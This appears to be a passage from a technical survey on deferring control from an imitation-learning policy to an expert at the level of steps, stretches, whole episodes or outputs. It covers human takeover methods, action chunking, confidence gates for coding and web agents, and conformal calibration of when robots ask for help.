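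Some newer results reduce the number of queries in related settings, but none of them removes the factor of H that comes from RAVIOLI's proof. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) considers a learner that chooses which of several experts to ask, and under realizability its number of queries over T rounds grows only like log T. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) studies imitators that learn the long-run value of actions. It gives an algorithm, OVI+, whose number of queries grows with the inverse square of the target loss instead of the inverse fourth power, so halving the loss takes 4 times as many queries instead of 16. The number still grows with H³ times the square of the largest possible value.

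Another approach is to fix the query rate directly. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025) sets a threshold for unfamiliarity using unlabelled on-policy states, so the user can choose in advance the expected share of steps on which the expert is queried. This is convenient when the expert's time is limited. But it does not control the miss rate, so a gate that queries the expert on exactly 5% of steps may still miss the steps where the learner needs help.

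*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) shows that judging each step separately increases the number of recorded episodes a learner needs. The learner has ordinary demonstrations from one environment. From a second environment, it has recordings of the expert's states without the expert's actions, such as dashcam footage from a new city. In the second environment, the learner must act as the expert would or stop. If it runs a separate test at each of an episode's H steps, the tests' errors add up, so each test may use only 1/H of the permitted error. The required number of recorded episodes then grows with H², even when an episode can lose only one point in total.

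Their algorithm, SeqRejectron, removes this factor by evaluating the episode so far as a whole. It picks one policy that fits all the demonstrations and a small set of others, called validators, that also fit them. The car follows the chosen policy until a validator disagrees with it, then stops. The danger is that the unknown expert would disagree with the chosen policy before any validator does.

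A symmetry argument shows why a few validators are enough. Draw K validators at random, and draw one more policy the same way to stand in for the expert. Each of the K + 1 policies is equally likely to be the first to disagree, so the chance that the stand-in alone disagrees first is at most 1/(K + 1). With 99 validators, this is 1% per episode, whether the episode has 100 steps or 10,000. Goel and colleagues use a result from game theory to extend the argument from a random stand-in to every policy that fits the demonstrations, including the expert's own.

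For 1,024 policies, a target of 0.1 and H = 100, the number of recorded episodes falls from about 7 million to about 700, ignoring constants. Goel and colleagues count no loss after the car stops, so someone else has to drive the rest of the way.

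## Handing over a stretch of steps

An expert who takes over a car from an imitator can drive for one step and hand it back, or keep driving. Under a fixed-block rule, the expert drives for a preset number of steps, such as 10. Under open-ended control, the expert drives until they judge, or a gate indicates, that the imitator can handle the car again. The expert can also drive to the end of the episode.

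### The price of a handover

To compare these rules, we can give each handover a price c and each expert step a price s, in the same units:

expert effort = c × handovers + s × expert steps

The earlier formulas for a supervisor's time are the special case in which s is 1 and c is the round-trip delay. When the expert is a language model, c includes processing everything the imitator has written so far.

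In the 100-step illustration, each step is difficult for the imitator with probability 0.01, independently of the others, and the gate recognizes every difficult step. Deferring single steps then takes an average effort of c + s per episode. If we divide the episode into ten blocks and give the expert every block that contains a difficult step, the effort is 0.956c + 9.56s. The blocks save 0.044 handovers and add 8.56 expert steps, so they are cheaper only when

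0.0438c > 8.56s, or c > 195s (approximately).

Fixed blocks are wasteful partly because they include steps before the difficult one. Suppose instead that the expert takes over at the difficult step and then decides whether to drive for one more. With probability 0.01 the next step is also difficult, and staying saves a handover. Otherwise, staying wastes an expert step, so it is worthwhile only when 0.01c > 0.99s, or c > 99s. Because the steps are independent, the same calculation applies at every later step. A block of 10 is therefore never the best choice, since the expert should drive to the end of the episode if c is above 99s and hand back at once if it is below.

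The table sets s to 1. A c of 30 corresponds to a round trip in the earlier LazyDAgger example, where each of the two switches took 15 units.

| Rule | Handovers | Expert steps | Effort at c = 30 | Effort at c = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 1 | 1 | 31 | 301 |
| Fixed blocks of 10 | 0.96 | 9.6 | 38 | 296 |
| 10 steps from each difficult step | 0.92 | 8.8 | 36 | 285 |
| First difficult step to the end | 0.63 | 37.2 | 56 | 227 |

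Difficult steps often cluster, though. Suppose they come in runs of 10, for example because of roadworks, and each run fits exactly into a block. Both methods then take 10 expert steps per run, but deferring single steps takes 10 handovers and deferring a block takes one, so blocks have the lower total at any positive c. If a run straddles two blocks, deferring both takes two handovers and 20 expert steps, and the total is lower than for single steps only when c is above 1.25s. An expert who takes over at the first difficult step and hands back after the last needs one handover and 10 steps wherever the run falls.

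The comparison assumes that control returns to the imitator after every step. If the expert keeps control whenever the gate would immediately fire again, one-step deferral becomes open-ended control and takes the same effort.

More generally, the expert should keep control while the probability that the next step is difficult exceeds s/(c + s), provided this probability only falls as the road stays easy. With c = 30 and s = 1, the cutoff is about 3%. The probability is below the cutoff for the independent steps and far above it for the roadworks.

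Handing over a stretch of steps can also reduce the remaining mistakes. Suppose the gate misses each difficult step with probability 0.1, independently. With single-step deferral, the imitator handles an average of one step in each run of 10 difficult steps. If the expert stays until the run is over, the imitator handles only the steps before the first detection, an average of about 0.11 per run.

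### Who starts and ends the takeover

Kelly and colleagues had another reason to prefer stretches when they designed HG-DAgger in 2018. They argue that switching control at every step weakens the feedback a human driver gets from the car and feels like a lag in the controls. Drivers may then change how they steer, which makes their labels worse. Switching between two policies can also cause instability, even if each policy is stable on its own.

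In HG-DAgger, the human decides when to take control and when to hand it back. Kelly and colleagues tested it on a two-lane road with stationary cars about every 30 meters. In the version with a real vehicle, the obstacles were simulated, and the driver took control by turning the wheel and returned it by pressing a button. The imitator trained on 10,000 initial labels and on the driver's actions during takeovers, which added about 2,000 labels in each of five rounds, though the last round added fewer because the imitator had learned to avoid situations that needed a takeover.

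In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or behavioral cloning, as measured by collisions and departures from the road. The comparison counted expert labels, which doesn't distinguish one long takeover from many short ones and leaves out the time the driver spends watching. Kelly and colleagues warn that the method is unsuitable when a human can't quickly recognize and react to danger.

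An earlier method, SafeDAgger, replaces the watching human with a classifier that predicts whether the imitator's action would differ from the expert's by more than a threshold. The same classifier decides when to return control, so if it wrongly predicts a small difference, a takeover can end almost as soon as it starts. Hoque and colleagues designed LazyDAgger to make takeovers longer and less frequent by using a stricter threshold for handing back than for taking over. For example, the expert might take over when the predicted difference in steering exceeds 10 degrees and hand back only when the difference falls below 2. While the expert is in control, its actions are visible, so LazyDAgger measures the difference instead of predicting it. It also adds noise to the expert's executed actions so that each takeover covers a wider range of states.

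On three simulated locomotion tasks, LazyDAgger needed 60% fewer switches than SafeDAgger on average, and it performed about as well as DAgger with 88% fewer expert actions. The expert was a trained policy, so these figures don't reflect human fatigue or confusion. In a simulated fabric-smoothing task, LazyDAgger used fewer switches than SafeDAgger but more expert actions, so which one takes less effort depends on the ratio of c to s. Hoque and colleagues report a cutoff latency above which LazyDAgger takes less total effort. With a physical robot handling fabric, switches again fell by 60% and the success rate was 60% higher. Their setup assumes that the robot can pause while it waits for the supervisor, which a car in traffic usually can't do.

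ThriftyDAgger, from later in 2021, adds risk to unfamiliarity as a trigger for takeover, so that it can catch familiar but delicate steps, such as placing an object on a shelf without disturbing its neighbors. Hoque and colleagues trained a network to estimate the chance of reaching the goal if the imitator continues, with later success counting for less. Control returns to the robot only when its proposed action is close to the human's and its estimated risk of failure is below the median for states it has visited.

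The user sets a budget for how often the gate may fire, for example on 1% of steps. ThriftyDAgger sets a threshold for each measure so that 1% of previously visited states exceed it. Since either measure can trigger a handover, the gate would fire on between 1% and 2% of those states. The budget limits the number of handovers but not their length, so it controls the total effort only if switching control takes much more effort than the steps that follow.

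In a user study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots while doing a separate concentration task. Compared with the next best algorithm, ThriftyDAgger improved the people's performance by 58% and the robots' by 80%, with fewer handovers and fewer human actions. It also reached a 100% success rate on a simulated peg-insertion task and a physical cable-routing task when the gate stayed on during execution. That rate is for the robot and its supervisor together, and the robot alone may do worse.

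### Experts who take over late

HG-DAgger relies on a human who notices trouble promptly. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) studies what happens when the human is distracted or waits to see whether the robot will recover.

They model lateness as tolerance for accumulated error. The expert adds up the error scores of the imitator's actions over a recent window of, say, 30 steps, and takes over when the total exceeds a threshold α. Suppose a drifting car adds 0.1 per step. An expert with α = 0.5 takes over after 6 steps, and one with α = 2 after 21. An expert with α = 4 never takes over, because 30 steps of this drift add up to only 3. A single large error can still trigger a takeover at once.

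A late takeover spoils more steps of the current episode and also changes what the imitator learns. If the driver takes over just before the car hits a tree, the recorded labels show how to avoid a tree at the last moment, but not how to correct the drift that took the car off the road, because HG-DAgger records no labels while the imitator drives.

In an experiment by Zhu and colleagues, training on these recordings made the imitator perform worse as the delays grew, although noisy demonstrations can make an imitator more robust. The experiment used a simulated humanoid robot, with a trained policy as the expert and the same number of expert labels in each condition. HG-DAgger's average reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with average delays and 3,343 with long ones, a 20% drop from short to long.

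Their correction, Learning from Delayed Intervention (LfDI), tries to identify which of the imitator's earlier actions led to the takeover. It learns an error score for each action by comparing pairs of stretches. If one stretch triggered a takeover at threshold α and another did not at the same or a lower threshold, the first must have the higher total error. To keep the scores realistic, LfDI also adds noise of a known size to expert actions and trains the score to match that size. It then trains the imitator to copy the expert where labels exist and to choose actions with low predicted error everywhere, including during the drift before a takeover.

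Human drivers supplied the data for three simulated driving tasks. They rated how late each takeover was on a four-point scale, from a minor mistake to a crash they could no longer prevent. Zhu and colleagues raised the target threshold as the imitator improved, to mimic growing trust. Some delays also occurred naturally, because drivers failed to react in time or waited for the car to correct itself.

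In the results, a "termination" means that the car collided, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

| Task | HG-DAgger progress | LfDI progress | HG-DAgger terminations | LfDI terminations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 510 distance units | 928 distance units | 85% | 34% |
| Roundabout | 61% completed | 72% completed | 36% | 24% |
| Intersection | 52% completed | 51% completed | 45% | 40% |

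The highway gain is large, but it came from more than 2,200 takeovers, the most in any of the experiments. LfDI also trained on extra drives without a supervisor. When it didn't use those drives, its distance fell to 833 units and its termination rate rose to 50%. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the drivers' own ratings with the target thresholds, the distance fell to 706 units. LfDI therefore depends on fairly accurate reports of lateness, although it did better than HG-DAgger even with these less accurate labels. An older method that treats all steps well before a takeover as good was terminated in every highway episode.

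On the humanoid, LfDI raised the reward from 3,344 to 3,863 with data from late takeovers. This closes a little over 60% of the gap to HG-DAgger with short delays, although the results varied a lot between evaluations. Taking over promptly would still have been better than correcting for late takeovers, at least in this simulation.

### Taking over a coding task at a random turn

A language-model expert can take over at any turn without having watched the earlier ones. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, from December 2025, the imitator started each bug-fixing task, and the expert took over once and finished it. The researchers drew the takeover turn uniformly between 0 and 30. The expert received the earlier turns, rewritten in its own format, with no indication that another model had produced them.

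The procedure has practical advantages over labelling every turn of the imitator's attempt. Because the expert completes the task, the researchers could run the tests and keep only the attempts that passed. Some looping attempts still passed, so they also removed any that repeated the same action three times in a row or issued at least 20 consecutive file-reading commands. They trained only on the expert's turns in the remaining attempts.

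The main imitator was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model that had already trained on 2,000 attempts by the expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It made one pass over 2,308 tasks from the SWE-smith collection, with the expert taking over partway. Together they solved 62.3% of them, while the imitator alone solved 36% in runs on SWE-smith tasks. The training tasks came from successful runs by the expert, so a high success rate after the takeover isn't surprising.

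After training, the imitator worked alone on SWE-bench Verified:

| Additional training data | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 full expert attempts | 36.0% |
| 961 takeover attempts and 961 full expert attempts | 39.0% |
| 961 takeover attempts and 2,000 full expert attempts | 40.0% |

The fairest comparison uses similar amounts of data. The model trained on the even mixture of 1,922 attempts solved 23 more of the 500 tasks than the model trained on 2,000 full expert attempts, a gain of 4.6 percentage points. Chance would typically produce a difference of about 3 points on this test, so this somewhat larger gain is moderate evidence for takeovers. Training on the imitator's own successful attempts made the model much worse. Training on the imitator's turns within the takeover attempts as well erased nearly all of the gain, leaving a score of only 31.8%.

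A smaller experiment used a 7-billion-parameter imitator and a 32-billion-parameter open model as the expert. Takeover attempts raised the imitator's score on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the test, from 13.3% to 17%, again a larger gain than full expert attempts gave. Removing the loop filter lowered the score to 11%, below the starting score.

These results show that training on what an expert does after an imitator's start can help, but they don't show when the expert should take over. An expert who takes over at a random turn may interrupt an imitator that is doing well, or arrive long after it has gone wrong. In one example, the imitator spent 29 turns failing to find the bug before the expert took over. A gate could have called the expert earlier, perhaps when the imitator began repeating itself, but the researchers didn't compare random takeovers with any gate. They also didn't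 test returning control to the imitator once the expert had found the bug.

The researchers compared early, middle and late takeovers, with 372 takeover attempts in each group and the same number of full expert attempts added. Imitators trained on takeovers at turns 0 to 6 solved 31% of tasks, compared with 32.4% for turns 7 to 15 and 32.6% for turns 16 to 30. The researchers conclude that later takeovers help more. However, the early and late groups differ by only 8 tasks, and all three scores are close to the 31.2% that the imitator scored before this training.

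Late takeovers could plausibly be more useful because they supply labels in states that full expert attempts rarely reach. Using numerical representations of the histories, the researchers found that imitators and experts diverged sharply between about turns 10 and 30 and kept diverging afterward. But late takeovers also contain fewer expert turns, and the researchers had to discard every attempt that the imitator submitted before the switch, so the late groups contain a different selection of tasks.

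A later comparison by Li and colleagues gives more direct evidence about the effect of the length of control. Turn-by-turn mixing beat a single takeover. The expert labelled every turn under both schedules, so the difference came from which states the attempts reached rather than from the number of expert labels per attempt.

### Chunks that the imitator executes without looking

Robots that use action chunking also act in stretches, but without an expert. An expert who takes over for 10 steps can adjust each action to what happens, while an imitator executing a 10-step chunk doesn't observe the state again until the chunk ends.

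Chunking delays deferral if the gate checks only between chunks. Suppose a chunk lasts 10 steps and trouble is equally likely to start at any of them. A check at the start of each chunk then detects the trouble 4.5 steps late on average, and up to 9 steps late. Even an expert that responds instantly therefore takes over late, as a distracted human would. The gate can avoid this delay by checking at every step and cancelling the rest of the chunk when it detects trouble.

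In *SegDiff*, Cao, Cao and colleagues (2026) do something similar without an expert. Their robot stores the unexecuted part of its plan and compares it with a new prediction based on the latest observation. If the old plan no longer fits, the robot discards it. They warn that averaging an outdated plan with a new one can make the robot respond too slowly. A gate could use the same mismatch to decide when to call the expert.

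Executing actions in chunks delays the response to trouble, but one argument for it is that it reduces compounding error. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for systems that are stable without feedback, in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. An imitator that reacts to every small drift can amplify it, as in the construction by Simchowitz and colleagues. During a chunk, the imitator doesn't react to the drift, so the system's own stability has time to shrink it. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that the drift shrinks by 20% per step and each new plan can triple what remains. Chunks of at least 5 steps then keep the drift from growing overall, because 3 × 0.8^5 is just below 1.

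The theorem bounds the total squared deviation from the expert's path by a constant times the squared error on the expert's states, and the constant doesn't grow with the horizon. It requires the learned policy to be stable in some simulated model of the system, which needn't match the real system. It also requires the imitator to execute the chunk of steps it predicts, so the guarantee doesn't apply if the imitator predicts many steps but carries out only one before planning again.

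Zhang and colleagues trained imitators to control a robot that hangs up a tool, using 100 demonstrations with full information about the state. The imitators succeeded much more often when they executed slightly longer chunks of actions, but chunking failed badly on a simulated running robot that is unstable without feedback. For such systems, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding noise to the expert's actions in some demonstrations and recording the intended actions as the labels, so that the training data shows how the expert corrects small deviations. They prove that this avoids exponential growth in error for smooth systems, without calling the expert again during training.

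In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (August 2026), Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues tested whether compounding error explains why robots benefit from long chunks in practice. They propose that imitators' short memory is usually more important than compounding error. Human experts rely on what happened earlier, while many imitators see only the last one or two camera frames. If a person pauses before inserting a table leg, two frames from the middle of the pause don't show how long it has lasted. An imitator that decides anew at every step may therefore pause forever, while one that executes a chunk of steps can continue through the pause to the insertion.

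To test this, Zeng and colleagues wrote a memoryless expert, a program that assembled simulated furniture using only the current and previous states. They then made a second version with hidden plans, pauses of up to 16 steps and repeated alignment movements. All the imitators saw two frames and predicted 15 actions, but executed between 1 and 15 of them. Imitators of the memoryless expert did best when they executed one action at a time, while imitators of the second version did best when they executed an intermediate number. Zeng and colleagues found the same pattern in three other simulated tasks when they compared memoryless experts with human ones.

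They also reduced compounding error directly, on the furniture task. If compounding error were the main reason for chunking, better coverage of the imitator's states should make short chunks much more attractive. With only 100 demonstrations, even the imitator of the memoryless expert did best with chunks of 4 actions. Going from 200 to 1,000 demonstrations shifted the advantage only slightly toward shorter chunks. Three rounds of HG-DAgger, with 40 corrections each, also caused a slight shift for the memoryless expert and no clear shift for the other expert. The corrections fixed missed insertions but not endless realignment, perhaps because they too contained hidden behavior.

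The two studies' findings conflict less than their explanations do. Zhang and colleagues used 100 demonstrations in their tool-hanging experiment, and Zeng and colleagues also found that compounding error plays a substantial role at that scale. Zeng and colleagues suggest another possible cause of the tool-hanging result. The expert succeeded only about 70% of the time, and keeping only its successes could make its behavior appear to depend on hidden information. Chunking can thus limit compounding error when data are scarce and the system is stable by itself, but this isn't necessarily the main reason long chunks work in practice. The direct test of compounding error covered only one simulated task, so the relative importance of compounding error in other tasks is uncertain.

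Longer memory may remove the need for long chunks. With 1,000 demonstrations from the expert with hidden behavior, imitators that saw 12 to 20 frames and executed fewer than 4 actions at a time succeeded in 93.2% of trials. The best two-frame imitator reached 90.6%, with chunks of 6. On a physical robot that had to tip one pill out of a bottle, an imitator with eight frames and chunks of 2 succeeded in 90% of 20 trials. The best two-frame imitator used chunks of 8 and succeeded in 75%. With so few trials, the difference could be due to chance, but the simulated tasks showed the same pattern. If the imitator observes again after every action or two, the gate can also check each new decision, so the expert can take over before a bad plan is carried out in full.

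## Deferring a whole episode or a whole output

The largest unit a system can defer is the entire task. It can decide from the task description alone to give the task to the expert before the imitator starts, or it can let the imitator finish, reject the result and have the expert do the task from the beginning.

Deciding whether to defer before an episode starts works even when actions are irreversible, because the imitator never acts in the deferred episodes. But the gate has to predict trouble up to H steps ahead. Deciding after the imitator finishes lets the gate use a full record of what the imitator did, but rejecting the work only helps if the imitator's actions can still be discarded, which is true of a bad summary but not of a drive that ended in the barrier. Reviewing finished work also wastes the imitator's effort on every rejected episode.

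### Accepted episodes and the horizon

When the gate accepts an episode before the start, the imitator acts alone for all H steps, so the first-mistake argument applies as before. If a is the share of episodes that the gate accepts and ε_a is the imitator's error rate in them, then

loss ≤ a × ε_a × H(H + 1)/2

Suppose 20% of drives are at night, and the imitator's error rate is 0.004 per step at night and 0.00025 by day, which averages 0.001. Deferring every night drive lowers the bound from 5.05 points to 1.01 at H = 100, and from 20.1 to 4.02 at H = 200. The bound is lower but still grows with the square of H, as it does with a gate that defers single steps.

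If a reviewer of finished work misses a share m of the episodes that contain a mistake, the εH² bound for a cloned policy falls to mεH², which is still quadratic in the horizon H for fixed m.

The expert's share of the work grows too. If trouble arises independently with probability u at each step, an episode contains some trouble with probability 1 − (1 − u)^H:

| Trouble per step | H = 100 | H = 200 | H = 1000 |
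|---|---|---|---|
| u = 0.01 | 63.4% | 86.6% | over 99.9% |
| u = 0.001 | 9.5% | 18.1% | 63.2% |
| u = 0.0001 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 9.5% |

The share approaches one as H grows. To keep it at 10%, u must be about 0.105/H, or roughly one troublesome step in 9,500 for a 1,000-step task.

A reviewer can reject fewer episodes than a gate that decides in advance. In the earlier illustration, 1% of steps were unfamiliar and the imitator erred on half of them. A perfect reviewer would reject only the 39.4% of 100-step episodes that contain a mistake, and would accept those in which the imitator handled every unfamiliar step correctly.

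Trouble at different steps of an episode often isn't independent, and whole-episode deferral can then be the right choice. If one bug report in ten concerns a programming language that the imitator never learned, the gate can detect this from the report and defer the task. The deferral rate stays at 10% however long the tasks are.

Deferring the whole task can also take less expert effort than deferring single steps when the task is hard to join midway. Suppose an expert needs 5 units of effort to read a task description, 30 to catch up with a task in progress, and 1 for each step. A whole 100-step episode then takes 105 units and each single-step deferral takes 31, so deferring the whole episode takes less effort once it contains four or more scattered difficult steps. If the expert can't continue someone else's work at all, the whole task is the smallest unit that can be deferred.

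### How well gates judge a whole task

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to estimate whether a coding agent built on the same model would succeed on 100 software tasks. The models gave estimates before the agent started, when they could read the code but not run it, and after it finished, when they could also read the agent's proposed change.

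Kaddour and colleagues measured the AUROC, the probability that a gate ranks a random success above a random failure. Guessing gives 0.5. The estimates made in advance scored 0.62, 0.53 and 0.64 for the three models, and the reviews of finished work scored 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55. The differences aren't statistically significant, but seeing the finished work didn't help much. They suggest that a plausible-looking change reassures the reviewer. In one failed task, the estimated chance of success rose from 45% in advance to 82% after the model saw the change.

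The estimates were also far too high. One model's reviews predicted 73% success on average, but its agent succeeded on 35% of tasks. Moving the gate's threshold can correct for uniform overconfidence but not for a poor ranking. Telling the reviewers to look for bugs improved the ranking for two of the three models, though again not significantly.

Review worked better in *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study of five models doing web research. The agents stated their confidence at every step. Their final confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85, but halfway through, none of the signals tested averaged above 0.60. The agents often switched lines of search, so their confidence halfway through could refer to a line they later abandoned.

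About 62% of the runs failed. A gate that flagged every run with confidence below 90% at the halfway point would catch 96% of the failures, but it would flag about 93 runs in every 100. At the end of the run, the same threshold would catch 76% of the failures and flag about 54 runs in every 100, but roughly a third of the runs it accepted would still be failures.

Li and colleagues then compared two ways of using the confidence scores. In one, they told the agent to reflect and replan during the run when its confidence was low. In the other, they let it finish and then restarted it with a warning that its previous answer was probably wrong. Restarting gave higher accuracy for a similar number of steps, with both models tested and on all three benchmarks. This is only indirect evidence for deferring after the run ends, because the restart went to the same model rather than to an expert, and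 the two methods differed in more than their timing.

Restarting was also easy because searching the web leaves nothing to undo. On a set of command-line tasks, where actions change files, confidence was more informative halfway through than it was for web search. Its AUROC was 0.66 to 0.78 at that point and 0.79 to 0.87 at the end. Waiting for the finished result therefore helps less on these tasks and may do more harm.

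The two studies' results for finished work differ widely. One possible reason is that the reviewers in the first study could not run the code, while the command-line agents rated work they had carried out and observed themselves. The tasks and models also differed.

A system that rejects a finished run can still keep part of it. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) describes a method for finding a stretch of consecutive steps that contains the decisive error with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The system can then restore the state from just before that stretch and continue from there. This requires saved states, and an expert who takes over must be able to continue from the imitator's work.

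### Tokens, remainders and whole outputs compared

Rayan and Tewari compared units of deferral directly, using two kinds of learned gate. Their token-level gate decides at each position whether the imitator or the expert supplies the next token. Both then continue from the resulting mixture. Its loss at position j is

- the imitator's error at j, if the gate keeps the imitator's token
- the cost of using the expert at j, if the gate defers.

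The total is the average over all positions. The expert's cost can be a fixed price, or it can reflect the expert's own errors.

The one-time gate chooses a single position j from which the expert completes the output. Its loss is the error in the imitator's part before j plus a loss for the expert's part from j onward, which can include the expert's errors and a penalty that rises with the number of deferred tokens. If j is the first position, the expert produces the whole output, and if j is the position after the last token, the imitator does. Whole-output deferral is the special case in which the gate may choose only between these two positions.

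Both losses are hard to minimize directly because they jump when a decision changes. Rayan and Tewari train the gates on smooth substitutes, and prove that minimizing these leads to the best gate when data are unlimited and the gate can be any function.

In the first task, the imitator was a small T5 language model and the expert was a larger one. Both summarized news articles in at most 20 tokens, and the score measured how many words a summary shared with a human-written one. The second task was to find a short tour of 50 cities. A neural network proposed a tour, and a conventional solver completed it. This task had no token-level gate because the solver can't choose just the next city.

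For each gate, Rayan and Tewari plotted the system's loss against the number of deferred tokens and measured the area under the curve. The table shows how much smaller this area was than with random deferral. Standard deviations over five runs are in brackets.

| Gate | Summaries | Tours |
|---|---|---|
| Best whole-output rule | 0.35% (3.50) | 6.23% (2.14) |
| One-time gate | 2.35% (4.03) | 11.52% (2.41) |
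| Token-level gate | 7.63% (0.93) | – |

The gains on summaries look small partly because even an ideal gate, with the best possible accuracy at every level of deferral, would have improved on random deferral by only 15.5%. The token-level gate achieved about half of that. Two simple token-level rules, which deferred whenever the imitator was unsure of its next token, gained 5.5% and 5.1%, so most of the token-level advantage came from the smaller unit and not from the learned gate. Learning mattered a lot on tours, where handing over at the point where the network was least sure of its next city did worse than random deferral.

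The evidence for the one-time gate on summaries is weak. Each run used only 100 test examples, and the standard deviation of 4.03 is larger than the gain of 2.35%. An appendix reports the same average area but a gain of 2.50% with a standard deviation of 0.80, so it is unclear how noisy the result is. Rayan and Tewari also trained one-time gates with different sets of permitted positions and reported the best one, which slightly favors the one-time gate. The token-level gate handled only summaries of fewer than 15 words, while the one-time gate's training data included summaries of up to 20 words.

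On summaries, the one-time gate gained 2.50% when it could choose from only four positions and 1.17% when it could choose any position. Neighboring positions lead to nearly the same result, so a gate with many choices has to use limited data to learn distinctions that hardly matter. On tours, the gain was 10.95% with every position allowed and 11.52% with 45, a difference well within the noise. Allowing too few positions also hurt, as the gain on tours fell to 6.13% with five, about the same as for whole-output deferral.

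The outputs are too short to test how the comparison changes with the horizon. The experiment also measures effort by the number of deferred tokens rather than handovers, so ten scattered tokens count the same as ten in a row. If each handover took much more effort than a token, the one-time gate could do better, because it needs at most one handover per output.

### One guarantee for the episode, with questions at each step

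Limiting errors at each step isn't enough for a developer who wants to limit failures per episode without handing over whole episodes. *CORA* (2026), for example, presents a method that controls the rate of harmful actions among those a phone-operating agent executes. If that rate is 1% and the actions are independent, only 37% of 100-action episodes are free of harm. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that accurate confidence at each step doesn't guarantee accurate confidence about the whole run, partly because earlier decisions change which states come later.

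KnowNo, introduced in *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023), solves this problem by calibrating on whole episodes. At each step, a language model proposes four possible actions for a robot, adds a fifth option for "not listed", and gives each a probability. The robot keeps every option whose probability is above a threshold. If one option remains, the robot acts on it. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose and executes that choice, which makes this deferral rather than just a label query.

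To set the threshold, the developers collect example episodes in which the robot takes the correct action at every step. Each episode's score is the lowest probability the model assigned to any of its correct actions. Suppose there are 19 example episodes, the two lowest scores are 0.04 and 0.11, and the developers set the threshold at 0.11. A new episode from the same source is equally likely to take any rank among the 20 scores, so its score has at most a 2/20, or 10%, chance of falling below the threshold.

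An episode's lowest probability reaches the threshold only if all its probabilities do. The robot can therefore apply the same threshold at each step, without knowing what comes later, and still keep the correct action throughout at least 90% of episodes. Setting a threshold from ranks among past examples is called conformal prediction.

The guarantee normally requires new cases to resemble the examples, and a robot's actions affect the cases it meets. But as long as the robot keeps the correct option and the person picks it when asked, the robot stays on the kind of path the examples followed. If it drops the correct option, the episode already counts as a failure, so what happens afterward doesn't affect the guarantee.

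Limiting the chance of any mistake in an episode to 10% limits the expected loss to 10% of the maximum reward for an episode. With one point per step over H steps, that is 0.1H, which grows linearly with the horizon. But the robot has to ask more questions on longer tasks. The lowest of 1000 probabilities is usually lower than the lowest of 100, so the threshold falls and the robot keeps more options at each step. If steps are independent, the chance of dropping the correct option at each step can be at most about 0.105/H. A gate that defers single steps must also reduce its error rate per step in proportion to 1/H to keep its loss linear.

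Ren and colleagues tested this on a robot arm that sorted three toy food items according to a simulated person's preferences. They aimed for 75% success. Over 50 trials, the plan was right in 76% and the robot completed the task in 74%. Without help, the plan was right in 41%. The robot asked for help at 58% of steps, but 92% of trials included at least one question, so deferring every such trial would have given the person nearly all of them. Counting only the episodes with at least one question, as Foster and colleagues do in their lower bounds, would hide most of the steps the robot handled without asking.

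The guarantee assumes that new tasks come from the same source as the examples, that the person always answers correctly, and that the robot can carry out the chosen action. It also holds only on average over tasks, so the failure rate may be higher for some kinds of instruction. Labelling 400 multi-step examples took about four hours.

*Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024) applied the same idea to teams of robots, and *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) applied it to translating instructions into formal logic. In both, the correct answer at one step can depend on earlier answers, so the examples again contain correct answers up to each step.

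In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) drop the assumption that the robot can carry out whatever it chooses. Their robot samples ten possible action sequences for the next phase of a task, such as grasping or placing a cup, and a learned world model predicts the outcome of each. A vision-language model then compares descriptions of these outcomes with the instruction. If the predictions and descriptions are accurate, the robot can reject a sequence because of its outcome before carrying it out.

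The options include "none of the above". If several options pass the threshold, the robot asks a question in words. If only "none of the above" passes, it asks the person to take control. In the cup task, people supplied 6% of the steps with this method, compared with 10% under HG-DAgger and 16% when the robot called for help whenever several copies of the policy disagreed. In a harder insertion task, the figures were 5%, 6% and 26%. Yuan and colleagues count a spoken question as one step, so the comparison depends partly on how much effort a question takes. The comparison also leaves out the time people spend watching under HG-DAgger. The tasks had only two or three phases, so these results provide little evidence about long horizons.

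They recalibrate whenever the policy learns from new interventions, because the old examples no longer match its behavior. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) addresses a related problem, in which a car's new policy changes how pedestrians react to it. Its method starts with a cautious policy, then repeatedly collects data, recalibrates and updates the policy. *INSIGHT* (2025), a study of when robots should request help, uses conformal thresholds meant to limit missed requests to 20%. The thresholds' guarantee holds formally only when the calibration examples and the new episodes come from the same distribution, which may no longer be true after a change of task or policy.

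A different approach controls how often a gate interrupts runs that would have gone well. In *Learn then Bet*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) learn simple rules that detect signs of trouble in a coding agent's run, such as a repeated action followed by a tool failure. One sign is weak evidence, so their system accumulates evidence over the run. It multiplies a running score by a number above 1 when a rule fires and by a number below 1 when none does, and intervenes when the score reaches 1/α.

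For example, suppose that at each step of a healthy run, the chance that a rule fires is at most 20%, whatever happened before. The score could start at 1 and be multiplied by 2.5 after a step on which a rule fires and by 0.625 after any other step. In a healthy run, the average multiplier is then at most 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. By a standard result in probability, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, however long the run. Four firings in a row take the score from 1 past 20. Chen and colleagues use a weaker condition on the average firing rate, and also bound the chance of missing a run that needs intervention.

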